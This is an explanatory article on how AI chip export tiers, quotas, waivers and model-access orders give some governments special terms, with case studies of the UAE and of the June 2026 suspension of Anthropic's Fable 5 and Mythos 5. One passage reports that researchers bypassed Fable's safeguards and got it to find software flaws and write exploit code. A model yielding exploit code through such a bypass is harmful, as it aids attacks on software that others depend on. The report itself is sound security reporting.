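# Special terms for some participants in international AI safety and compute-sharing arrangements

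## What a carve-out is, and which AI arrangements have them

In late June 2026, the European Union and several European governments joined Pax Silica, a US-led pact to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals. At the time, the White House was restricting those governments' access to the strongest American AI models, as Axios reported in *Trump puts allies on notice*.

Governments now negotiate over who may buy advanced chips, who may use a powerful AI model or test it before release, who gets time on a jointly owned supercomputer, and what safety promises states make to one another. In each area, some governments ask for terms that others do not get, such as a larger chip quota or an exclusion for their intelligence services. These exceptions differ a good deal in who can grant or revoke them, so the terms used to describe them need to be precise.

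### The terms

A *common rule*, such as a speed limit, is an obligation or entitlement that applies to every participant unless an exception applies. A *carve-out* is an exception that frees a named participant, a class of participants or a field of activity from the common rule, or gives it more than the rule allows. For example, traffic law exempts ambulances on emergency calls from the speed limit.

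An authority grants a *waiver* when it decides not to apply a rule in a particular case. US law reserves shipping between American ports for American-built ships, and in 2017 the government waived that law for ten days so that foreign vessels could carry supplies to Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria. An *opt-out* lets a participant choose not to be bound by part of an agreement. Denmark negotiated one from the euro in 1992 and still uses the krone. An *escape clause* lets any participant suspend an obligation for a time under stated conditions. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the 1947 treaty behind today's world trade rules, a member may suspend a tariff cut when a surge of imports causes or threatens serious injury to its producers.

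An authority decides whether to grant a waiver, and the applicant can only ask for one. A state negotiates an opt-out for itself, and the other states cannot remove it without reopening the agreement. Any member can invoke an escape clause but must show that its conditions are met.

A *tier* is a group of countries that a rule treats alike, defined by a list or by criteria. For example, the World Bank lends to its poorest members on softer terms than to middle-income ones, based mainly on income per head. Tiers differ somewhat from the other terms, because a rule that sorts countries from the outset may contain no common rule to depart from. But countries bargain over tiers in much the same way, asking to move up or trying to stay in a higher one.

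### Open criteria and named states, joint rules and one supplier's law

Some exceptions are open to any state that meets a criterion, like the escape clause in the trade agreement. Others belong to a state by name, like Denmark's opt-out. A government that doesn't meet a criterion knows what it would have to change, but one that wants a named state's exception can only argue that its own case is similar. This use of one exception as grounds for claiming another is the *precedent effect*. The two types are sometimes hard to tell apart, because a drafter can write a criterion that only one country meets, and an official can apply an open criterion with so much discretion that only favored states qualify.

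Who controls the exceptions also depends on who made the rule. States that agree a rule together also agree its exceptions, and a member that dislikes a proposed exception can object or ask for something in return. When a single country supplies the good and its own law governs who receives it, that country grants and withdraws exceptions alone. After the June episode, the US Commerce Department lifted its export controls on Fable and Mythos, two models from the American developer Anthropic, but it kept the power to withdraw access. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, objected to this kind of unilateral control, telling Axios that trusted partners should take part in setting such controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed."

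Much of what is called an international regime on AI is American export law that other countries depend on. A foreign government that gets favourable terms under that law usually has no vote on the rule and no treaty right to its exception.

The two distinctions are independent. America's visa waiver scheme is one country's law but has published criteria, including a low visa refusal rate. Denmark's opt-out is a named exception in a treaty that all the members negotiated.

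### Why governments can ration compute

*Compute* is the computing power used to train and run AI systems, most of it from specialised chips in data centres. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argued for four reasons that compute is easier to control than data and algorithms, the other technical inputs to AI.

- Large-scale AI work often takes thousands of chips in one large data centre with a heavy draw of electricity, which makes it detectable.
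- A seller can keep a physical chip from a buyer, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and pass on.
- Officials can measure computing power and verify how much of it someone has.
- A small number of firms dominate the key steps of chip production.

The fourth reason is especially important. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A few cloud companies, led by Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent out much of the resulting computing capacity. A government with authority over one of these firms can affect buyers almost everywhere.

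Together these properties make compute something a state can offer in return for a safety commitment. The state can withhold chips from a country that refuses the commitment, or set a measurable quota and raise it as the country complies. It can also watch for large undeclared data centres. Sastry and colleagues describe several tools that would help, including an international registry of AI chips, reports from cloud providers on large training runs, and multiparty control meant to prevent risky runs. They present these as illustrations, disagree among themselves about which are desirable, and warn that control over compute could concentrate power in too few hands.

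A supplier can cut off rented computing time at once, but it cannot easily recall chips it has already shipped. A supplier that doubts whether a partner will keep its promises therefore has a reason to rent out computing time rather than sell chips.

All of this has value only while the recipient cannot easily get compute elsewhere. Sastry and colleagues listed better algorithms, smuggling and "decoupling" from the controlled supply chain as ways the leverage could weaken. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they can buy under licence, because China was building up its own chip industry, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also thought that industry was probably "many years behind." President Trump said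 the same day that if America does not sell chips to the Chinese, "they'll make them themselves," as KJZZ reported in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The low order count suggests that access to a second-best American chip would win fewer concessions from Beijing than from a government with no chip industry, though it does not prove that Chinese chips are good enough.

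### Four kinds of arrangement

**Chip export rules** are the most developed of the four, and they are national law. The Commerce Department decides which chips may leave the United States and for whom, and American rules have at times sorted countries into tiers. A licence for a restricted chip works as a waiver. On 16 November 2026 the department extended its restrictions on China to chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies could rent computing power that they could not lawfully import. CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* notes that Washington regarded this as a loophole. A rule on remote access reaches further than a rule on shipments because it also constrains the third countries that host the data centres. Those countries may also be affected by Trump's statement on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data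 centres abroad. KJZZ reported that he announced penalties for companies that try.

**Access to restricted models and testing** is newer and less settled. A *frontier model* is one at or near the most capable level of its time. Trained models are easy to copy once somebody has the files, but a developer that keeps a model on its own servers can choose who uses it, and a government can order it to exclude some users. The arrangement also includes *pre-release testing*, in which a government institute or another outside body checks a model for dangerous capabilities before its public release. Few states can do this well. Britain's AI Security Institute dates from 2023, and its American counterpart has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). A country without such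 an institute has to rely on the findings of a country that has one, so states can also share test results unequally.

**Pooled supercomputers** differ because the participants own them together. The main example is the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), through which the European Union and participating states have jointly bought and run machines since 2018. Each machine stands in one country while several pay for it, so the partners need a rule for dividing its time. Computing time is finite, so any hour given to a favoured user is lost to someone else. An exemption from a reporting duty takes nothing so directly from the other members, which may be why they notice it less.

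**Agreements and declarations** range from treaties to statements at summits. One loose example came on 17 November 2026, when the chair of the senior officials' meeting of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) told reporters that members had reached an "important consensus" on AI, after discussions that covered its safe deployment, CNA reported. Governments don't need a carve-out from a statement like that because it doesn't oblige them to do anything. They ask for written exceptions when a text would, so exceptions are often a sign that a document has some force.

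### What the United States and China have announced

No binding worldwide AI safety regime exists. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention is a treaty, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and its parties are not required to apply it to national security. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have so far exchanged announcements but made no binding agreement on AI safety.

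In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva that May. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*.

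At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi named that dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI) and added a line of communication for incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted by The Korea Times in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The dialogue covers risks and benefits, and the next exchange is due by November. Neither measure obliges either state to limit anything. Trump also did not offer access to American technology. "I'm not looking to open it up," he told reporters, according to CBS News in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

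Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, around the APEC summit. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. Trump told the APEC meeting that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, as Veja reported in *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. On 20 November, back at the White House, he announced that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us." KJZZ noted that he did not say what the guardrails would contain, give a date, or explain how they would apply.

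Bessent gave the only substantive detail the same day, in a television interview that The Straits Times reported. He said both that humans would take part in "any military decisions" involving AI and that no "major military operation" would begin without a human. The second version does not cover smaller operations, and neither government has defined "major". The Czech news site Centrum.cz, in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, questioned whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. It also noted that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting mentioned human control but no limits on military systems. For now, the military commitment is known only from the American description.

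At the end of November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), or published any text of the guardrails. Until a text appears, there is no common rule from which anyone could claim an exception. There is also no sign of an exchange of access for safety. The Commerce Department tightened its chip rules three days before the leaders met, and Beijing objected. Brookings lists the chip controls and China's access to American models among the questions the dialogue still has to address.

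On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a wider arrangement, a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety among the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. It would rest on four principles, which 10 Downing Street set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand*: human control over AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of the AI Security Institute. The target for signing is November 2027, according to the Associated Press. On 4 December Enikos.gr, relaying a Politico analysis in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, reported that few people knew what form the compact would take and that it would need American and Chinese approval. It added that Britain would probably make no substantial move at the Miami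 summit later that month. One senior figure familiar with the British discussions described the plan as almost a "coalition of the willing." If Britain starts with willing countries and leaves the United States and China for later, those two will be well placed to ask for special terms.

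## How export rules sort countries for access to AI chips

The United States has already tried to set terms for AI hardware country by country. In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department published a rule that put every country in one of three tiers and gave most of them a chip quota. The Trump administration abandoned the rule four months later, two days before companies had to comply, and has since relied on deals with individual governments and on licences that officials decide case by case.

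### The three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, set out the scheme in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. By default, anyone exporting an advanced AI chip from the United States, or a foreign-made chip that relied on American technology, would need a licence for any destination. A buyer's tier determined how easily it could avoid that requirement.

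The top tier had eighteen foreign destinations: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company there could receive chips without a licence if it certified that it would not pass them to outsiders, or rent outsiders enough computing power to train the most advanced models. Ownership mattered as well as location, so a data centre in Paris with a parent company in Warsaw did not qualify.

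BIS gave two reasons for choosing these eighteen. Their governments had acted against diversion (the passing of chips to forbidden users), and their firms worked in an environment that would encourage uses of AI in line with the interests of the United States and its partners. A government outside the group could not easily tell whether it met either criterion, and the second is especially vague. BIS described how a country could get a higher quota, but not how it could join the top tier.

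The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS kept its existing rules for them and would refuse licences by default.

Every other country fell into the middle tier by default. BIS would presumptively approve licences there until the country had used up its quota, and then refuse them. Each country had the same quota, so India, with 1.4 billion people, had the same allowance as Luxembourg.

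### What the quota meant in chips

BIS set the quota at 790,000,000 units of *total processing performance* (TPP), the measure of chip performance on which American export rules rely. A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for AI training when the rule came out, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

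989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 chips

*BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, also gives a limit of about 50,000 high-end chips in total for 2025 to 2027. A country that bought newer, faster chips would have reached the limit with fewer of them.

The same division converts the other thresholds.

| Threshold | TPP | H100-class chips |
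|---|---|---|
| Licence-free small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Country quota, 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 |
| Country quota after government assurances | 1,580,000,000 | 99,800 |
| One nationally validated operator in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| The same operator in 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |
| Data-centre threshold in the November 2026 rule | 12,000,000 | 760 |

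Several of the 2025 figures convert to almost exactly round numbers of H100s, which suggests that the drafters counted in H100s and then converted to TPP.

### Ways to get more than the quota

The quota was less restrictive than it looked, because buyers in the middle tier could get some chips outside it. The simplest way was to import no more than 1,700 H100s a year, which required no licence and would cover most universities and ordinary businesses. The exporter had to ship to the buyer without using a distributor, and notify BIS when shipments passed 3,200,000 TPP, or about 200 H100s.

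Data-centre operators that wanted more chips could apply to become validated end users. BIS and other agencies would vet an operator once, after which it could import chips without a licence for each shipment. The operator had to meet requirements for cybersecurity, staff vetting and supply chains. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists these requirements and a public dashboard of each country's remaining quota.

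This status had two versions. A *national* validated end user could be based anywhere outside the embargoed group and received an allowance for each country where it operated. The allowance rose every quarter until 2027. BIS set the allowance to keep each operator about twelve months, or one generation of models, behind the computing power needed for the most advanced training.

A *universal* validated end user had to have its headquarters in the top tier or the United States. It could build data centres almost anywhere under one authorisation, subject to geographic limits:

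- It could place no more than 25% of its total AI computing power outside the United States and the top-tier countries.
- It could place no more than 7% in any one of those outside countries.
- An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States.

An American cloud company with a million H100s could have put up to 250,000 of them in middle-tier countries, but no more than 70,000 in any single country, such as India or the UAE. These limits constrained American companies as well as foreign governments, and kept most of the largest operators' computing power in places the US government considered safe.

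BIS could also raise a country's quota by up to 100% if its government negotiated directly with Washington and gave suitable assurances about protecting the chips. A company applying for a licence could start this process by asking for an increase and naming the foreign officials BIS should contact.

However, a middle-tier government that wanted a lot of compute would have done better to help a local company pass the security review for validated operators than to negotiate a doubled quota. Chips that went to validated operators did not count against the host country's quota, and by 2027 a single national operator could have held 320,000 H100s, more than three times the doubled quota. BIS wrote that it intended the quotas to encourage companies to seek validated status.

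### Objections from the middle tier

The list of eighteen countries split organisations whose members expected equal treatment from Washington. It included only ten of the European Union's 27 members, leaving out Poland and Portugal among others. It also left out nineteen of NATO's 32 members, as well as Switzerland, Israel and India.

This was a problem for the European Union both in principle and in practice, because its members share a single market. A Spanish cloud company could have bought chips freely, but it would have needed American permission to rent a Polish customer enough of them to train a frontier model. On the day Washington announced the rule, European Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič objected to the restrictions on some member states. They asked for the whole Union to be able to buy American chips without limits, and argued that it was an economic opportunity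 for the United States, not a security risk.

*BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (Nikakhtar, 2025) describes considerable pushback from allies and from leaders of the American AI industry, who argued that the rule could weaken competitiveness and innovation. But some AI companies publicly supported the rule, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025). BIS (2025) recorded 67 public comments.

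On 13 May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (Swanson, 2025) reports that BIS's reasons included the burden on industry, the effect on American innovation, and diplomatic tension with partners relegated to "second-tier" status. The partners' objections probably contributed to the decision, but a new administration with its own view of AI exports had also taken office, and it's hard to say how much foreign complaints alone would have influenced the previous one.

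No objecting government seems to have obtained a special term. The regulation remained in place after BIS stopped enforcing it, and a copy from late July 2025, CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740*, lists the same eighteen countries in the top tier and none under the heading for raised quotas. By then, governments had little reason to negotiate for a top-tier place or a raised quota.

Rescinding the rule helped some middle-tier countries more than others. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) explains that BIS kept its earlier controls, which required licences for China and most of the Middle East. Those controls did not cover ordinary shipments to Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel or India, so these countries faced neither the threatened quota nor a general licence requirement. The Gulf states still needed a licence for every large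 purchase, which gave each of them a reason to negotiate separately with Washington.

### The United Arab Emirates as a case

The UAE had money and plentiful energy, and it wanted to become a centre for AI. It also had close ties to Chinese technology companies, which worried American officials. In May 2025, the month BIS dropped the tiers, the two governments signed an AI cooperation framework and announced a vast data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. According to press reports at the time, the plan was for up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, about a fifth of them for G42, an Emirati AI company. That yearly total would have been ten times a middle-tier country's three-year quota, though the validated-operator schemes would have narrowed the gap.

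In return, the UAE promised to prevent the diversion and misuse of American technology and agreed to match its purchases with investment in AI infrastructure in the United States. Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026) reports that the Emirati government reaffirmed the investment pledge as a condition of later access. Neither commitment requires the UAE to test AI models or limit what it trains.

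Export approvals came more slowly than the announcements. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements, and gave the same allowance to Humain, a Saudi company. The allowance doesn't show how many chips arrived, and it was a small fraction of the reported annual plan.

In July 2026 BIS went further and amended the regulations themselves, moving the UAE from country groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026). American export law sorts countries into lettered groups, and a country can belong to several at once. Group A:5 is for close partners, while the D groups mark particular concerns, such as chemical and biological weapons (D:3) or missile technology (D:4). BIS cited two reasons for the change: the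 countries' military partnership and the UAE's promise to protect American technology.

Press accounts of this change differed. Some described advanced chips as licence-free for the whole country, which National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) corrected. Hawkins (2026), in *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*, referred more narrowly to the Emirati government. A:5 membership would normally have ended the licence requirement for chips, but BIS kept that requirement for the UAE and then exempted recipients by name. They fall into three groups:

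- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.
- G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42, for 270 days.

The two Emirati companies' exemption ends on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts, as Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026) notes. To remain approved, they must either become "U.S. companies" or apply to BIS for an advisory opinion, a written decision on their case. Other private Emirati firms can also apply for one. BIS considers an applicant's compliance record and American security and foreign policy interests, but National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) calls the process "undefined". A firm not on the list still needs a licence, though BIS presumes it will grant one.

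The UAE's favourable status is therefore partly nominal. An Emirati start-up has the presumption of approval but few of the other benefits of A:5, while Microsoft's subsidiary in the same country can import chips freely. The named exemptions also make the flow of chips harder for outsiders to track, because licence counts will miss purchases by recipients that no longer need licences.

### Export promotion and an opening to China

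The Trump administration also promotes American AI abroad through the American AI Exports Program, which the president ordered set up in July 2025. Groups of American companies propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications for particular foreign markets, and the government can support the packages it selects with loans and diplomatic help. A country that attracts a package may get special treatment in the form of better financing or more attention from Washington, but the exporters still have to follow the chip rules.

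Even the rules for China loosened. In January, BIS (2026) replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP and a memory bandwidth limit, provided the exporter met further conditions. Nvidia's H200, which has about the same computing performance as the H100, falls within these limits. BIS had planned in 2025 to refuse China such chips and give Portugal a quota of them. A year later, Portugal could buy them without a quota, while sales to China needed case-by-case approval.

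### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026 BIS released an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency considers public comments. It formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its tiers and the validated-operator schemes built on them. BIS had never enforced that rule, so the repeal changed little in practice. The new controls concern remote access, meaning the renting of chips in overseas data centres.

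Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies from the embargoed countries or Macau. That is about 760 H100 chips, at 15,824 TPP each. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays an estimate of about 750. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the company itself operates.

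For example, a data centre that rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company provides about 15.8 million TPP, which is above the limit. Splitting the work between two sites that operate together doesn't avoid the limit, because BIS adds up capacity across linked data centres. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the limit is less than half of what a buyer could have imported without a licence under the Diffusion Rule's small-order exception.

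The control also covers chips already abroad. If an operator starts renting installed chips to Chinese customers above the threshold, it needs American permission for the change of use (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get a licence. If a foreign data centre won't tell its supplier who its customers are, BIS presumes the supplier knows that a licence is needed.

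BIS will review applications case by case. It has not explained which factors it will weigh, or what happens to an operator that applies on time but has no answer after 90 days, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

A separate part of the rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the roughly forty countries for which exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to almost any buyer. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these five unusually high and can add more countries later. American-headquartered companies can still receive chips there without a licence if the supplier files monthly reports. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can. Shortly before the rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard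 USA reports. Malaysia was still listed, but the announcement could help it argue for removal.

The law firms' summaries mention no exemption for allies from the remote-access control. It applies to data centres in every foreign country, so an operator in Britain or Japan that serves Chinese customers above the threshold needs a licence, just as one in Malaysia does. American-run data centres are not exempt either. The main exception depends on the type of work. A data centre may provide computing power for systems that only rank or suggest products and content, such as the recommendation tools of online shops and social networks, if the supplier reports the arrangement. The UAE keeps the treatment it won in July for chip shipments, but that treatment does not override the new control, so G42 can import chips without a licence and still need one before it rents more than 12,000,000 TPP to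 a Chinese company.

It is unclear how much of the rule will survive a challenge. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it clearer authority over such services, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale therefore doubts whether BIS has statutory power for every part of the rule. BIS also said, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the writing of the rule, which the firm takes as a sign of a split inside the government.

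### Published tiers against case-by-case licences

Published tiers make it easier for companies to plan. Under the Diffusion Rule, a company in Warsaw could look up Poland's three-year quota, check how much was left and calculate whether its order would fit. The law BIS relies on calls for export rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely", and a table of quotas meets that standard better than case-by-case review of applications.

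But the tiers were predictable only while the administration wanted them, which was for four months. A government that had planned its data centres around the published quota would have relied on a rule that never applied. The UAE's named exemption may have been more useful to its holders, although part of it has a nine-month limit. For countries that depend on US export law, a change of policy in Washington is probably a greater risk than vague licensing criteria.

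Case-by-case decisions give the supplier more leverage over a particular government than a general rule does. Under the Diffusion Rule, any country in the middle tier could raise its quota by up to 100% on much the same terms, by giving assurances that it would protect the chips. Washington could not easily have used the rule to ask for investment in American data centres, because the increase was already tied to those assurances. With the UAE, it could ask for both assurances and investment. The April 2027 deadline gives Washington another chance to set terms for G42.

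The tiers, by contrast, could influence dozens of countries and companies at once, without negotiating with each one, because every operator knew what it would gain from better security. A national operator that passed the review could eventually hold more than six times its host country's quota. BIS never enforced the rule, so nobody knows how many operators would have accepted those terms.

Both systems invite lobbying. With a published list, governments and companies argue about how countries are sorted, and much of that argument is public. In 2025 the countries disadvantaged by the list could complain together. With individual licences, each applicant has reason to seek its own approval and little reason to help the others, and outsiders may never learn what an applicant offered or why it succeeded. For example, the list of exempt companies in the UAE, eight American and two Emirati,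 is public, but BIS has not set out in detail how another company could join it. This lack of detail favours applicants with good access to officials, whether or not anyone has used such access improperly.

The UAE's success also sets a precedent. A neighbour that still needs licences can point out that the US government accepted a defence partnership, promises against diversion and a large investment, and can offer the same. Under the tiers, it would have known in advance what it had to do to get a higher quota. Now it has to infer the requirements from the UAE's deal, and the US government can always respond that the UAE was a special case.

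## How governments gain or lose access to restricted AI models

US controls also apply to AI models themselves. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic shut off its two newest models for all customers worldwide because the US government had ordered it to exclude foreigners. Allied governments spent the following months trying to regain access or to get terms that would still hold after another order. Most of what they obtained came from companies or from the informal consent of US officials, so the US government could take it away as quickly as it had in June.

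### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software, which helps attackers as much as defenders, so the company held it back from general sale. Instead, it gave about 50 organisations access through a programme named Project Glasswing so they could find and repair weaknesses in important software. According to Anthropic, they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by the start of June.

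Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) announced the programme's extension to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic chose suppliers of power, water, health care and communications, along with companies and nonprofits that maintain code that many others rely on. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving the model.

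The Financial Times, citing one unnamed person, named fourteen of the countries, which Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists as Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. All but India and Switzerland had been in the top tier of the abandoned chip rule. Anthropic said it had worked with the US government on the expansion, but did not say how much officials influenced the choice of countries.

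Glasswing gave access to individual organisations, and their governments got none directly. For example, a power company in Spain could scan its own systems while officials in Madrid still couldn't study the model. The European Union had to negotiate separately to examine what Mythos could do. Anthropic offered it access in early June after weeks of talks, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

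The advantage would not last long in any case. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release theirs without safeguards. Defenders had roughly that long to repair their software, so even a few weeks' delay was harmful.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of its next model. Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners.

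Three days later, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

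The department used export law, under which giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). One order could apply to both a French engineer in San Francisco and a bank in Paris. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. It said its other models would stay available. That should have included Mythos Preview, but Chatham House describes the EU as losing the access it had just won.

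The US order made no exception for allies. Unlike the 2025 chip rule, which had tiers, it treated all non-Americans alike. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but under the order its staff had no more right to use the model than any other foreigners.

The letter contained no details of the security concern. Anthropic later traced it to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency (NSA) raised concerns.

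Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit. If those tests are right, the bypass gave foreigners nothing they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, although it also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre considered Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong.

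The order treated the two models alike, although the security case was stronger for Mythos 5. Anthropic describes that model as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts.

### The G7 talks and the end of the controls

At the G7 summit in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, several delegations raised the ban with American officials, mainly with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on the sidelines of the opening dinner. They discussed a scheme to let "trusted partners" use advanced American models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*. A White House official said only that the president's team was keeping communication open with allies and working on the security concerns.

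One of Reuters' diplomatic sources said the partners could be countries or companies. A list of countries would work like a chip tier, and a government on it could expect access for its own agencies and testers. With a list of companies, a French bank might get access while the French state did not.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some companies, which Anthropic described as "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" (Fortune, 2026). Chatham House notes that all of them were from the United States. Four days later the department lifted the controls on both models.

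| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General public, worldwide | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | Approved US organisations |
| 1 July | General public, worldwide | A set of US organisations, with foreign partners still waiting |

Lutnick attached conditions to lifting the restrictions. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the department could restore the restrictions if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised American agencies earlier access to its most capable new models, with staff and computing power to help test them.

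Foreign users regained access to Fable through a deal between Anthropic and the US government, and their own governments had no part in it. Anthropic made the promises, and the US government judges whether it keeps them. If Anthropic fails to report an attack, a hospital in Lyon could lose the model even though the hospital did nothing wrong and France never agreed to the terms.

### Approval without a licence

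From 30 June, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give foreigners access to Mythos 5. It still had good reason to consult the government, having already received one surprise order, and it kept doing so before restoring access for its international partners. Americans regained access first.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI limited access to a model, though it had received no order to do so. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. The administration cleared the model for a broad launch in early July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

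Governments' access to restricted AI models has little formal basis. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, set up a voluntary scheme and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. It asks developers to give the US government up to 30 days with a "covered frontier model" before its first release to trusted partners. Chatham House mentions reports that officials cut the period from 90 days after lobbying. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) says the NSA's director sets the secret standard for which models are covered and decides which ones meet it. Nobody has published criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

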